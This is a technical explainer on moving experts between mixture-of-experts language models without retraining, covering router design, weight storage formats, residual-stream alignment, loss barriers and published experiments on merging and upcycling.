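# Moving experts between mixture-of-experts language models without retraining

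## How a mixture-of-experts model stores and uses its experts

A mixture-of-experts language model keeps most of its weights (the numbers learned in training) in thousands of small networks, called experts, and runs only a few of them on any given piece of text. The model's files store the experts as separate blocks of numbers, so anyone with the files of two such models can copy an expert from one into the other. However, the copied expert may not do anything useful unless the combined model is trained further.

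Moving experts between models is attractive because copying a weight takes almost no computation. *Assembly of Experts* (Klagges, Dahlke and colleagues, 2025) estimates that pretraining takes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per weight. If experts were interchangeable, a developer could add a skill from someone else's model by copying the relevant experts' weights.

### From a dense layer to a sparse one

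A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention first adds information from the other tokens in the sequence, and a feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector separately. By then, the vector already carries the relevant context (Deng, 2026, *From Mixtral to Kimi K3*).

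Each of the two steps computes a correction and adds it to the vector. The running total, called the residual stream, passes from the first layer to the last and is the only channel between one layer and the next. An expert receives the sum of what earlier layers have added, and its output reaches the rest of the model only by being added to that sum.

In a dense model every token goes through the same feed-forward network. A mixture-of-experts layer has many such networks side by side, with different weights, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Many models also have one or two shared experts, which run for every token whatever the router does. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) writes the whole layer in one line:

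$$h = u + \sum_{i=1}^{N_s} E_i^{(s)}(u) + \sum_{i=1}^{N_r} g_i \, E_i^{(r)}(u)$$

Here *u* is the token's vector on arrival and *h* the vector on departure. The first sum runs over the shared experts and the second over the routed ones. The weight *g* is zero for every routed expert that the router did not select, and the model skips the computation for those. (Real models also rescale the vector before the experts receive it, a step the equation leaves out.)

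The expert itself is usually three matrices. Two of them, "gate" and "up", widen or narrow the token's vector to the expert's internal width. The third, "down", brings the result back to the width of the residual stream:

$$E(u) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,u) \odot W_{\text{up}}\,u\big)$$

SiLU is a simple nonlinear function applied to each number, and ⊙ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry. The three matrices only work as a set, because the down matrix depends on the order in which the other two produce the internal numbers. The gate matrix inside an expert is separate from the router, which some papers also call "the gate".

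### Scores, selection and the weighted sum

The router is a single matrix with one row per routed expert. ElKady, Radwan and Raza (2026), in *Mixture-of-Experts*, describe the textbook version. The router multiplies its matrix by the token's vector to get one score per expert, and a softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one. The layer then keeps the *k* experts with the highest numbers and adds up their outputs in proportion:

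$$z = W_r u, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad y = \sum_{i \in \text{top-}k} p_i \, E_i(u)$$

Many models then rescale the selected *p* values so that they sum to one again. ElKady and colleagues explain that when the router spreads its probability widely, the few selected experts receive only a small part of it, so the layer's output shrinks without rescaling.

Whether a layer rescales the selected experts' weights to sum to 1 matters when the number of experts changes. If a layer has four experts with scores 2, 1, 0 and 0 and runs the top two, their softmax weights are 0.61 and 0.22. Adding a fifth expert with score 0 lowers those weights to 0.56 and 0.21, because the softmax gives the new expert a share of the probability even though the layer doesn't select it for this token. With rescaling, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27 both before and after.

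Some models use a different function from the softmax. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, passes each score through a sigmoid, which maps it to a number between 0 and 1 independently of the other experts. Its successor, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), replaces the sigmoid with the square root of the softplus function. In its first few layers, DeepSeek-V4 uses no learned scores and assigns experts with a fixed hash function of the input token's identity. A router row from DeepSeek-V3 would therefore not mean the same thing in DeepSeek-V4, even though the same company developed both models.

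Training a router has a well-known failure. A few experts do slightly better early on, the router sends them more tokens, they improve faster for it, and the rest never learn much. ElKady and colleagues call this expert collapse. The standard remedy is a load-balancing loss, an extra term in the training objective, which in the form used by the Switch Transformer (an early large mixture-of-experts model) is

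$$L = \alpha \, E \sum_{i=1}^{E} f_i P_i$$

with *E* the number of experts, *f* the fraction of tokens that go to an expert, *P* the average probability the router gives it, and α a setting for how hard to push. The term is large when the same experts have both a high share of traffic and high probability.

Balancing the load in this way sends some tokens to experts that are not their best match. A newer method leaves the training objective mostly unchanged and gives each expert a bias, *b*. The layer selects the top *k* experts by score plus bias, and after each training step the bias goes up by a small fixed amount for underused experts and down for overused ones. The bias affects only which experts are selected, and the weights in the sum still come from the raw scores. In an experiment with a softmax router, *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* found that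 the method cut the measure of worst overload from 0.937 to 0.027 and made the language model very slightly better. DeepSeek-V3 relies on this method, but *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that, contrary to common belief, it also keeps a very weak balance loss to prevent extreme imbalance within a single sequence.

A token's route depends partly on which experts were busy during training, because each expert's bias reflects how heavily its original model used it.

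### DeepSeek-V3 in numbers

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the dimensions. The model has 61 layers. The first 3 have an ordinary dense feed-forward network and the other 58 have experts: 256 routed experts and 1 shared expert in each, with 8 of the routed ones active for a token. The residual stream is 7,168 numbers wide and an expert's internal width is 2,048. Each of an expert's three matrices therefore has 7,168 × 2,048 entries, and the rest is multiplication:

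- one expert: 3 × 7,168 × 2,048 = 44,040,192 weights, about 44 million
- the routed experts of one layer: 256 times that, about 11.3 billion
- the routed experts of all 58 layers: about 654 billion

The model has 671 billion weights, more than 97% of them in routed experts. The remaining 17 billion are in attention, shared experts, dense layers, vocabulary tables and routers. Routed experts make up a smaller share of the weights used for a single token, some 20 billion out of about 37 billion, because the model selects only 8 of them in each of 58 layers.

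The routers select which of the 14,848 routed experts run, but they make up only about 0.016% of the model's weights. Each router has 256 rows of 7,168 numbers, and all 58 together have roughly 106 million weights.

The number of experts varies a good deal between models, and so does the size of each expert. Mixtral 8x7B, a widely known early open-weight model, has 8 experts per layer, each with an internal width of 14,336, or 176 million weights. Later designs divide the same capacity among smaller experts. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes the largest of the models below, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Its developer, Kimi (2026), announced it as the first open model to reach 2.8 trillion parameters. The expert counts for DeepSeek-V4-Pro come from *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, a page of technical notes, and those for the smallest 2026 model come from Mistral AI's *Mistral Small 4*.

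| Model | Total weights | Active per token | Routed experts per layer | Selected per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 47 billion | 13 billion | 8 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 256 | 8 |
| Mistral Small 4 (2026) | 119 billion | 6 billion | 128 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 384 | 6 |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 896 | 16 |

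Mistral Large 4, Mistral's larger model of October 2026, has a trillion weights, of which 49 billion are active, as Franzen (2026) reported in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model*. Its weights are also public, so there are plenty of possible donor models.

Two of these newer models depart from the simple picture in ways that affect moving experts. Kimi K3 uses a version of a design that *LatentMoE* (2026) introduced, in which a projection maps the token's vector into a smaller space before it reaches the routed experts. These experts never receive the residual stream directly, so they are useless without their projection. The router still uses the full-width vector, according to the description of the design in *Grouped Mixture-of-Experts* (2026). DeepSeek-V4 widens the residual stream into several parallel copies and forms each layer's input from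 a learned mixture of them. Its experts keep their ordinary shape, but their input depends on the mixing weights, which would also stay behind in the donor.

### How a weight file stores an expert

A weight file is a list of named tensors (arrays of numbers). VeOmni's *Transformers v5 MoE Weight Loading*, a page from the documentation of a training library, compares the layouts of several models from Alibaba's Qwen family. Qwen3 stores each matrix of each expert as a separate tensor. For example, `model.layers.0.mlp.experts.0.gate_proj.weight` is the gate matrix of expert 0 in layer 0. Moving an expert in this layout means copying three tensors. Each layer has its own pool of experts, so expert 7 in one layer has no relation to expert 7 in the next.

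Qwen3.5 fuses all the experts of a layer into two large tensors, one with the joined gate and up matrices and one with the down matrices. Each expert is a slice of each tensor, so a tool that copies only whole tensors can't move one expert without moving the rest of the layer's experts. Qwen3-VL also fuses its experts but swaps two of the dimensions, so its tensors need transposing before VeOmni's code can load them.

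Most mistakes here are easy to notice because the software rejects a tensor of the wrong shape. A converter that joined the up matrix before the gate matrix would cause more trouble, because the shapes would match and the model would load and run, but every expert would compute the wrong function. Even without mistakes, the work can be considerable. ElKady and colleagues abandoned one training setup for a 35-billion-weight Qwen model partly because the software used its own naming scheme for experts, and the pretrained weights would have needed a multi-gigabyte remapping to fit.

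DeepSeek-V3 stores its expert weights in FP8, a format with 8 bits per number. Eight bits cannot cover a wide range finely, so each matrix has a second tensor, `weight_scale_inv`, with one scale factor for every block of 128 × 128 weights, according to DeepSeek's guide to the weight files. The true weight is the stored number times the scale factor of its block. An expert matrix of 2,048 × 7,168 divides into 16 × 56 blocks, so it has 896 scale factors.

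If someone copies the 8-bit numbers without their scale factors, the recipient's old factors stay in place. If one of those is 50% larger than the donor's, all 16,384 weights in that block come out 50% too large. Between closely related models, the factors may be similar enough that the damage looks like a mediocre result. The scale factors add about 11 kilobytes to a 44-megabyte expert, so there is no reason to omit them deliberately. Software can also drop them by mistake. In one of ElKady and colleagues' failed runs, a training library split up 4-bit weights and discarded their scaling data, which made the reconstructed weights meaningless.

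Precision can differ even between a model and its base version. The DeepSeek-V4 model card lists 4-bit expert weights for the chat models and 8-bit expert weights for their base models. Moving an expert from a base model to its chat model requires either changing the chat model's format or rounding the expert to 4 bits, and a rounded expert is no longer an exact copy.

All of this makes for a great many tensors. Klagges and colleagues counted 91,991 in the files of a DeepSeek-V3 model. By multiplication, about 90,600 of them belong to routed experts: three matrices and three sets of scale factors for each of 256 experts in 59 layers. (The 59th is an extra layer, stored after the main 61, that helps the model predict more than one token ahead. It has its own experts, which somebody swapping "all" the experts has to decide about.)

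### Five kinds of move

People use "moving experts" for operations that have little in common beyond the file format. Two words need fixing first. A transplant copies weights from a donor model to a recipient unchanged. A merge combines the weights of two or more models by a formula, such as an average, and the result contains no expert that existed before. The moves are these:

1. Swapping all the routed experts between sibling models, meaning models that developers fine-tuned from the same pretrained model. The recipient keeps its own attention, shared experts and routers. The DeepSeek-R1T Chimera, which Klagges and colleagues assembled from two siblings, is the best-known case.
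2. Swapping a single expert, or a handful, between siblings. In DeepSeek-V3 that means one block out of 14,848, which has to work alongside experts from a different fine-tuning run.
3. Removing experts and putting nothing in their place. There is no donor, but removal tests half of what a transplant needs, namely that the rest of the model keeps working when a part goes.
4. Adding experts that somebody built to fit, by training them against a fixed copy of the recipient or of a common ancestor. The router needs a new row for each one.
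5. Joining models with unrelated origins, which different developers pretrained from different random starting points.

Unrelated models can look related because their dimensions match. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 688-billion-weight model from another developer, slightly larger than DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights. Both models have 61 layers, a residual stream width of 7,168, an expert width of 2,048, and 256 routed experts, of which 8 are active. An A.X K2 expert in the right number format would therefore load into DeepSeek-V3 without an error, but that is no evidence that it would do anything useful there.

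Success with one kind of move is weak evidence that another kind will work. When a whole bank of experts moves, each expert keeps the help of the experts it trained with, which an expert moved alone does not have. If an expert was trained to be compatible, its success is little evidence that experts without such training will also work.

### What "without retraining" can mean

The phrase "without retraining" covers anything from no adjustment to a short training run. Strictly, it means copying in the expert's weights without changing any other parameter in the recipient model.

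A slightly looser definition of "without retraining" allows closed-form calibration, which means running sample text through the model, recording what the experts receive and produce, and using a formula to solve for better router weights. This needs data but no training loop. In DeepSeek-V3, it would change at most the 106 million router weights, plus 14,848 biases if the method adjusts those.

Training the router alone changes the same small set of numbers by gradient descent, the usual trial-and-correction procedure in machine learning. Although few weights change, the whole model must be in memory, because correcting a router in an early layer requires tracing errors back through every layer above it. ElKady and colleagues tried five standard ways of spreading their 35-billion-weight model, which is a nineteenth the size of DeepSeek-V3, over four 80-gigabyte processors for fine-tuning.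 All five failed, and fine-tuning ran only after they compressed the fixed weights to 4 bits.

If a result depends on further training of the experts or the whole model, it shows that the transplant was a good starting point for training, which is a much weaker finding than that the transplant worked.

The work of fitting an expert to a model can also happen before the transfer. An expert may need no adjustment when inserted because its maker has already spent weeks training it for that exact slot.

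## Why a moved expert needs a model that represents things the same way

An expert receives a vector from the residual stream and adds another vector to it, and what those vectors represent depends on the model. For example, one direction in the donor's residual stream may encode that a text is in French, because the donor's layers learned together to write to that direction and respond to it. Another model, pretrained from a different random initialization, may encode the same information in a different direction. A donor expert will run in that model without an error, but its matrices will read the wrong information from the residual stream.

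### A residual stream with two numbers

Suppose the residual stream has only two numbers, and the donor uses the first for how French the text is. One of its experts doubles that number and ignores the other:

$$E = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad E\begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 6 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The recipient has the same feature on its second axis, so the same text arrives as (0, 3). The copied expert multiplies the 3 by zero and returns (0, 0), where the useful answer would have been (0, 6). To get that answer, somebody has to exchange the two axes before the expert and exchange them back after it:

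$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P\,E\,P\begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix} = P\,E\begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = P\begin{pmatrix} 6 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 6 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both exchanges are necessary. With only the exchange before the expert, the output would be (6, 0), and the recipient's later layers would respond to a large amount of whatever its first axis carries. This would do damage, which makes it worse than the useless output (0, 0).

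The product *PEP* is itself just a matrix, so a converted expert costs nothing extra to run. The hard part is knowing *P*.

Real models don't keep one feature to an axis, and two of them can differ by any rotation. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, set out the general case. Take any orthogonal matrix *O* (a rotation or reflection, which preserves lengths and angles), apply it to the whole residual stream, and adjust every matrix that reads from the stream or writes to it. The result is a model with different weights and identical outputs. This works because RMSNorm, a common form of the rescaling step before each expert, divides a vector by a measure of its length, and a rotation leaves the length alone. (RMSNorm usually has learned scale factors for each coordinate as well, which have to go into the neighbouring matrices first.)

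If *O* turns the donor's coordinates into the recipient's, the conversion of a three-matrix expert is

$$W'_{\text{gate}} = W_{\text{gate}}O^{\top}, \qquad W'_{\text{up}} = W_{\text{up}}O^{\top}, \qquad W'_{\text{down}} = O\,W_{\text{down}}$$

For a residual stream as wide as DeepSeek-V3's, *O* has 7,168 × 7,168 entries, or about 51 million, more than the 44 million weights in the expert it converts. But the same *O* would work for every expert in every layer, because all the layers share the same stream.

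All rotated versions of a model make equally good predictions, so there is no reason to expect two models trained from different random weights to have the same orientation. An A.X K2 expert has the right shape for DeepSeek-V3, but the rotation it needs can't be worked out from its shape.

Two separately trained models are also not exact rotations of each other, so even the best-fitting rotation leaves some error. Theus and colleagues estimate *O* by collecting the weights along the residual stream in both models and finding the rotation that brings the two sets closest together, a problem with a closed-form solution. If the recipient has no feature for French at the depth where the expert is inserted, a rotation cannot supply one.

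### The numbering of experts

The numbering of experts within a layer is also arbitrary, so expert 7 in one model may have roughly the same function as expert 12 in another. In that case, if the donor's expert 7 were copied into the recipient's slot 7, it would receive tokens that the recipient's router selected for an expert with a different function.

Tran, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures*, worked out which changes of this kind make no difference. They write an expert's score as *w·u + b*, where *w* is its router row and *b* a constant, and they apply the softmax to the selected experts' scores only. A permutation τ may reorder the experts, provided each one takes its row and constant with it, and the same vector *c* and number *d* may be added to all the rows and constants:

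$$(w_i,\; b_i,\; E_i) \;\longrightarrow\; (w_{\tau(i)} + c,\;\; b_{\tau(i)} + d,\;\; E_{\tau(i)})$$

The layer computes the same function as before. Reordering is harmless because the layer's output is a sum, and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. The shift adds the same amount, *c·u + d*, to every expert's score. The top *k* experts stay the same, and in the softmax the common factor cancels:

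$$\frac{e^{s_i + c\cdot u + d}}{\sum_j e^{s_j + c\cdot u + d}} = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

A single router row transplanted from the donor carries the donor's arbitrary shift with it, so its scores may be systematically too high or too low compared with the recipient's.

Tran and colleagues also proved a converse, that the gate has no other symmetries, under certain conditions. If every expert runs for every token, no two experts may compute the same function, and no two pairs of router rows may have the same difference. The conditions for top-*k* selection with *k* above 1 are stricter:

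- Any two experts must differ almost everywhere, in the sense that no region of inputs, however small, exists in which they agree throughout.
- The differences between consecutive router rows must be linearly independent, meaning that no difference is a weighted sum of the others.

Even then, the theorem determines an expert's output only on the inputs the router sends to it. Its output on other inputs could be anything, since the model never runs it on them.

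The condition on router rows normally holds when a layer has far fewer experts than the residual stream has dimensions. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 255 differences between router rows in a space of 7,168 dimensions. Without the condition, two routers can produce the same function even though no reordering or common shift turns one set of scores into the other. With four experts, top-2 selection and a single input number *x*, this happens for router scores of (−2*x*, −*x*, *x*, 2*x*) and (−3*x*, −2*x*, 2*x*, 3*x*). Both routers select the same pair of experts for every nonzero *x*, with the same gap between the pair's scores.

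The theorem doesn't cover top-1 selection, because multiplying all the scores by any positive number leaves the selected expert unchanged, which adds another symmetry. The proof also assumes that experts use ReLU (a function that replaces negative numbers with zero), while the experts described earlier use SiLU. Adding the same number to every raw score leaves the weights unchanged under softmax, but not under the sigmoid scoring of DeepSeek-V3. There, two selected experts with raw scores of 2 and 0 would get rescaled weights of 0.64 and 0.36, and raising both raw scores by 1 would change the weights to 0.57 and 0.43. Reordering experts along with everything the router stores about them is still harmless in all of these designs.

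### Loss barriers

Researchers usually test whether two models line up by blending them. They move in a straight line from one model's weights to the other's and measure the loss (the prediction error, lower being better) along the way. If θ_A and θ_B are the two sets of weights and *L* is the loss, the loss barrier is the largest excess over what the two endpoints would lead one to expect:

$$B(\theta_A,\theta_B) = \sup_{t\in[0,1]} \Big[ L\big(t\theta_A + (1-t)\theta_B\big) - \big(t\,L(\theta_A) + (1-t)\,L(\theta_B)\big) \Big]$$

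If two models both have a loss of 3.4 and the worst blend of their weights has a loss of 5.4, the barrier is 2. When the barrier is close to zero, the models are linearly mode connected. According to *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026), models typically fail this test when their raw weights are blended along a straight line, but often pass once their symmetries are accounted for.

For a language model, the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct next token. A barrier of 0.7 means that the worst blend gives the correct token, on geometric average, about half the probability that the original models do. With a barrier of 5, it gives the correct token less than a hundredth of their probability.

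The test is only indirect evidence about transplants, because it blends every pair of weights in the same proportion, while a transplant takes some weights entirely from one model and the rest entirely from the other. A low barrier does suggest that weights in corresponding positions serve corresponding functions, which is also necessary for a transplant.

### Matching experts between two models

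Tran and colleagues' algorithm finds the correspondence from the weights alone, without running text through the models. It first pairs up the experts. One version compares router rows, after subtracting each model's average row to remove an arbitrary shift. The other compares the experts' own weights through the products $A^{\top}A$ and $BB^{\top}$, where *A* and *B* are the matrices into and out of the expert's internal layer. These products don't depend on the order of the internal neurons. Both versions compute a distance for every possible pair of experts, then use a standard method for assignment problems to find the pairing with the smallest total distance.

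It then reorders the neurons inside each matched expert. This step is necessary for blending but not for a transplant, because moving an expert's three matrices together preserves their internal order.

To test the algorithm, Tran and colleagues took a pretrained transformer, replaced the feed-forward network in its first layer, its last layer or every layer with a randomly initialised mixture-of-experts layer, and trained several copies with different random seeds. The image models were Vision Transformers of 1 to 12 layers, trained on datasets from MNIST (handwritten digits) to ImageNet. The language model was a 12-layer GPT-2 with a residual stream 768 numbers wide, trained on WikiText103 and One Billion Word. The mixture-of-experts layers had 2 to 16 experts and came in three designs: every expert active, top-2 selection, and top-2 selection with a shared expert.

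The hardest test replaced all the layers. These are the results for top-2 selection, averaged over six pairs of models:

| Model and data | Experts per layer | Loss of the trained models | Barrier before matching | Barrier after matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-layer image model, MNIST | 4 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.016 |
| 6-layer image model, CIFAR-10 | 8 | 0.91 | 0.47 | 0.053 |
| 6-layer image model, CIFAR-100 | 8 | 0.94 | 0.24 | 0.027 |
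| GPT-2, One Billion Word | 4 | 3.45 | 5.22 | 0.72 |
| GPT-2, One Billion Word | 8 | 3.42 | 6.18 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2, One Billion Word | 16 | 3.41 | 4.92 | 0.99 |

On images, matching removes about nine tenths of the barrier, leaving a small one. It also removes most of the barrier for the language model, GPT-2, but leaves a larger one. Across all three designs, the GPT-2 barriers fell from 3.9–6.2 to 0.57–1.17. At 1.17, the worst blend gives the correct word less than a third of its former probability. That makes it hard to call these models linearly connected, although Tran and colleagues conclude that connectivity persists in all their settings.

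Their other language comparison is cleaner. On the same text, apparently with only one layer replaced, full matching left barriers of 0.004 to 0.007, compared with 0.14 to 0.86 when the algorithm only reordered neurons without pairing experts. So the numbering of experts accounts for most of the mismatch in that setting. The algorithm also finds good pairings. In the image models with four experts, its choice ranked between second and fifth on average among the 24 possible orders.

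These results are limited by how much the models had in common. The experiments trained only the new layers. Attention, the token vectors and everything else stayed frozen and identical in every copy, even in the copies with all their feed-forward layers replaced. The frozen parts fix the axes of the residual stream, so any new expert had to learn to use the same axes as its counterparts in the other copies. The experiments therefore test the numbering problem with the axis problem already solved. Two large language models that different developers pretrained from scratch have both problems. They also have hundreds of experts per layer, while the models in these experiments had at most 16.

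Even the independence of the new layers is in some doubt. The main text describes the models as independently initialised, but an appendix describes them as starting from identical random weights.

In a side experiment, Tran and colleagues gave one feed-forward network in a pretrained model random weights and tested the model without further training. Accuracy fell from 90.5% to 76.6% at sorting news articles by topic, and from 93.8% to 87.5% at sorting encyclopedia entries. The damage was worst when they randomized the feed-forward network in the first layer. Because a model can still do this well after losing an entire feed-forward network, a recipient that still works after a transplant is very weak evidence that the transplanted expert is useful. Tests of any transplant have to compare the moved expert with a random expert in the same slot, or with none.

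For models that share no weights, the best evidence comes from Theus and colleagues. They aligned independently trained GPT-2 models, and independently trained Vision Transformers, by rotating the residual stream, reordering the neurons in each feed-forward layer and matching attention heads. With all three steps, they found straight paths between the models with low or zero barriers. Reordering alone often left a barrier, which fits the two-axis example, where neurons can be in perfect order and still read the wrong axes. The models were dense, so Theus and colleagues didn't have to pair up experts. One of their three alignment methods also adjusts the rotation and reorderings by gradient descent on the task itself, which is a form of training, though the functions the models compute stay fixed. The work makes it plausible that someone could convert an expert between unrelated models, but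 Theus and colleagues didn't attempt it.

### Why siblings fit, and for how long

Sibling models start from the same pretrained weights, so their axes and expert numbering initially match. Expert 7 in each sibling comes from the same original expert. Fine-tuning changes the weights only a little, so each feature's direction probably stays about the same. This is why the R1T Chimera could be assembled from two DeepSeek siblings without first matching their axes or experts.

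Fine-tuning can be long or short, and at some point the correspondence should wear out. Most of the evidence on when this happens comes from merging dense siblings. (In that literature "expert" usually means a whole model fine-tuned for one subject.)

Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, fine-tuned Qwen 3.5 models with 0.8, 2 and 4 billion weights on mathematics, code, instruction following, multilingual text and safety. They continued training to five times the number of steps that gave the best validation loss. The barrier between siblings rose steadily but stayed below 0.35 throughout. They attribute the low barrier to their training method, which freezes the original weights and learns a small low-rank correction to each matrix, so the models can't drift far.

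Although the barrier was below 0.35, a plain average of the five siblings had lost 14 to 23 percentage points of accuracy by the end of training. TIES, a merging method that discards small weight changes and resolves sign conflicts before averaging, did best with models trained well past their optimum. Kozodoi and colleagues conclude that the models were still compatible, and that plain averaging failed because it couldn't suppress the noise each had picked up.

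Merging seems to tolerate less training when models are fully fine-tuned, which lets every weight change freely. In *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025), merges of seven fully fine-tuned T5 language models performed best after only 256 training steps under every method except plain averaging. TIES got worse with longer training, contrary to the Qwen result. Kozodoi and colleagues suggest that their larger models and higher-rank corrections explain the difference, but neither experiment isolates the cause.

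*Model Merging* (2026) gives a reason short training helps. After one pass over the data, the change in a model's weights is a multiple of the gradient at the shared starting point, and gradients for different tasks taken at the same point can be added. Later passes compute gradients after the models' weights have diverged, which introduces an error that depends on the curvature of the loss.

None of this establishes how many steps it takes before an expert swap fails. A swap avoids one problem of averaging because it never blends two versions of the same weight, but the expert has to work at full strength among layers from another training run. Anyone planning a swap could first measure the barrier between the two siblings, which takes only a few evaluations. A high barrier would be a warning that the swap may fail, though a low one wouldn't guarantee that it will work.

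### Joining models with different pretraining

Wang, Peng and Yu (2025), in *Symphony-MoE*, tried to get past the restriction to siblings. Their method is a form of upcycling, which builds a mixture-of-experts model out of the feed-forward layers of dense models. They fine-tuned four dense models of the same shape: a general model and a mathematics model from Qwen2.5-Base, a code model from Qwen2.5-Coder, and a science model from the older Qwen2-Base. Each layer of the combined model has four experts, one from each source, and runs two of them per token. The procedure has four steps:

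1. Merge everything outside the feed-forward layers into one shared backbone. Token vectors and normalisation weights are simple averages, with special handling for tokens that only some models have. Attention matrices get spherical interpolation, which blends along an arc instead of a straight line.
2. Run 10.4 million tokens of sample text through the general model, which serves as the anchor, and through each of the others, and record the internal activations of every feed-forward network.
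3. Reorder the internal neurons of each non-anchor network so that its activations resemble the anchor's as closely as possible.
4. Add a randomly initialised router and train the router, the backbone and the experts together, for six passes over 5 billion tokens.

The first three steps need no training, but the fourth does, and all the published scores were measured after it. The natural comparison is Branch-Train-Mix, which leaves the feed-forward networks unchanged, averages everything else, and got the same training afterwards in this experiment. Drop-Upcycling, the strongest competing method, also randomises some of the expert weights. The averages below cover five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, code and truthfulness, and the last column gives scores on a medical test outside the training subjects.

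| Model | Average, 0.5-billion sources | Average, 1.5-billion sources | Medical test, 1.5-billion sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| General dense model alone | 28.5 | 41.0 | 30.4 |
| Branch-Train-Mix | 26.5 | 33.9 | 26.9 |
| Drop-Upcycling | 30.0 | 41.1 | 32.9 |
| Symphony-MoE | 31.8 | 44.1 | 35.3 |

Unaligned joining did worse than using the general model alone, and Symphony-MoE beat it by 10 points at the larger size. Wang and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to the reordering of neurons in step 3. This can't be right if the procedure is as they describe it, because reordering an expert's internal neurons and changing its three matrices to match doesn't change the expert's function. The experts stay separate in the combined model, so neuron 5 of one is never blended with neuron 5 of another. Training shouldn't make the order matter either, because the optimiser treats a weight the same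 way wherever it sits in the matrix. The supporting evidence includes centered kernel alignment, a measure of similarity between experts that doesn't depend on neuron order.

The gap more likely comes from the backbone. Wang and colleagues report that without neuron alignment, the average over the five benchmarks is 33.94 and the score on the medical test is 26.92, both identical to the Branch-Train-Mix results. That row looks like the Branch-Train-Mix baseline, which also has a cruder backbone, and not a separate run with only step 3 removed. In their other tests, plain averaging of attention matrices lowered the score by 6.8 points and plain averaging of token vectors lowered it by 3.9. These losses may not simply add up, but together they would account for the whole gap.

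A further test with Llama models serves as an accidental control. All four sources there came from the same Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion weights, so they were siblings and their neurons already corresponded. If neuron alignment were behind the gain, most of it should have vanished. Symphony-MoE still beat Branch-Train-Mix by about 9 points. (The published average makes it 11, but the five scores behind it average 45.2, not the 47.2 in the table.)

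The procedure doesn't rotate experts to match the recipient's axes, either. Averaging the four backbones makes sense only to the extent that the source models already share a residual stream. The training on 5 billion tokens, which can change every weight, has to correct any mismatch.

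## Why the router can send tokens to the wrong experts after a change

The router decides which tokens reach each expert, so a moved expert can make the model worse even if it reads the right axes and is in the right slot. The router was trained alongside one particular set of experts. If a developer changes those experts, the router or any earlier layer, tokens may go to experts that weren't trained to handle them.

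### How a router comes to match its experts

The ordinary training loss has no term that ties a router's scores to what the experts can do. *Coupling Experts and Routers in Mixture-of-Experts via an Auxiliary Loss* (Lv, Ma et al., 2025) points out that a router learns by trial and error. Its scores still come to match the experts' abilities, because each training token updates the router and the selected experts together.

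Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, worked out how this happens. Suppose a token with vector *u* goes to expert *i*. Let *w* be that expert's row in the router and *v* any row of the expert's own gate or up matrix. The gradients, which tell the training procedure how to change each weight, are

$$\nabla_{w} L = a\,u, \qquad \nabla_{v} L = b\,u$$

where *a* and *b* are single numbers. Both rows therefore move along the direction of *u*. The language-modelling loss gives no update from this token to the router rows of experts that the layer didn't select. After many tokens, a router row and its expert's input matrices are different weighted sums of the same token vectors.

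In finished models, experts depend on the same features that the router uses to select their tokens. Ahrac and colleagues gave 1,000 Wikipedia titles to OLMoE (a small open model), DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base. In all three, higher router scores correlated with stronger responses inside the selected expert. They then kept OLMoE's routing fixed and removed the component along each selected expert's router row from that expert's input. In 15 of 16 layers, this raised the loss 1.6 to 54 times as much as the median for other directions that the experts use.

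The load-balancing loss weakens this match because it adds a little of every token to every router row. Ahrac and colleagues trained two models with a billion weights each, one with the balancing loss and one with the bias method that DeepSeek-V3 uses. The average cosine similarity between router rows, which is 1 for rows pointing the same way and 0 for unrelated rows, was 0.57 to 0.63 with the balancing loss and 0.13 to 0.32 with the bias method. When rows are as similar as they were with the balancing loss, most of each score is common to all the experts, and only the small remainder determines which ones run.

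A router can choose poorly even before any change. Lv and colleagues added a training loss that makes each expert respond most strongly to its own router row, and a model with 15 billion weights improved from 63.5 to 64.6 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined four existing models and found that, on tokens where the model was unsure, the router's choice did not indicate which experts would do best, and better combinations of the same size existed. Some changes of expert are therefore improvements and should not be counted as errors.

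### Three ways to break the match

- **Averaged router weights.** Merging two models usually averages their routers too. The new router can select an expert that neither source would have selected.
- **A kept router with replaced experts.** The router rows still reflect the tokens that the old experts handled. This applies to the R1T Chimera, which kept its recipient's routers, and to any swap of a single expert that leaves the router row behind.
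- **Changed inputs.** A layer's router and experts may both be intact, but if an earlier layer adds something different to the residual stream, the router computes different scores.

Merging two whole models has all three problems because it also averages the experts. Swapping experts between sibling models avoids the averaging but still has the other two problems.

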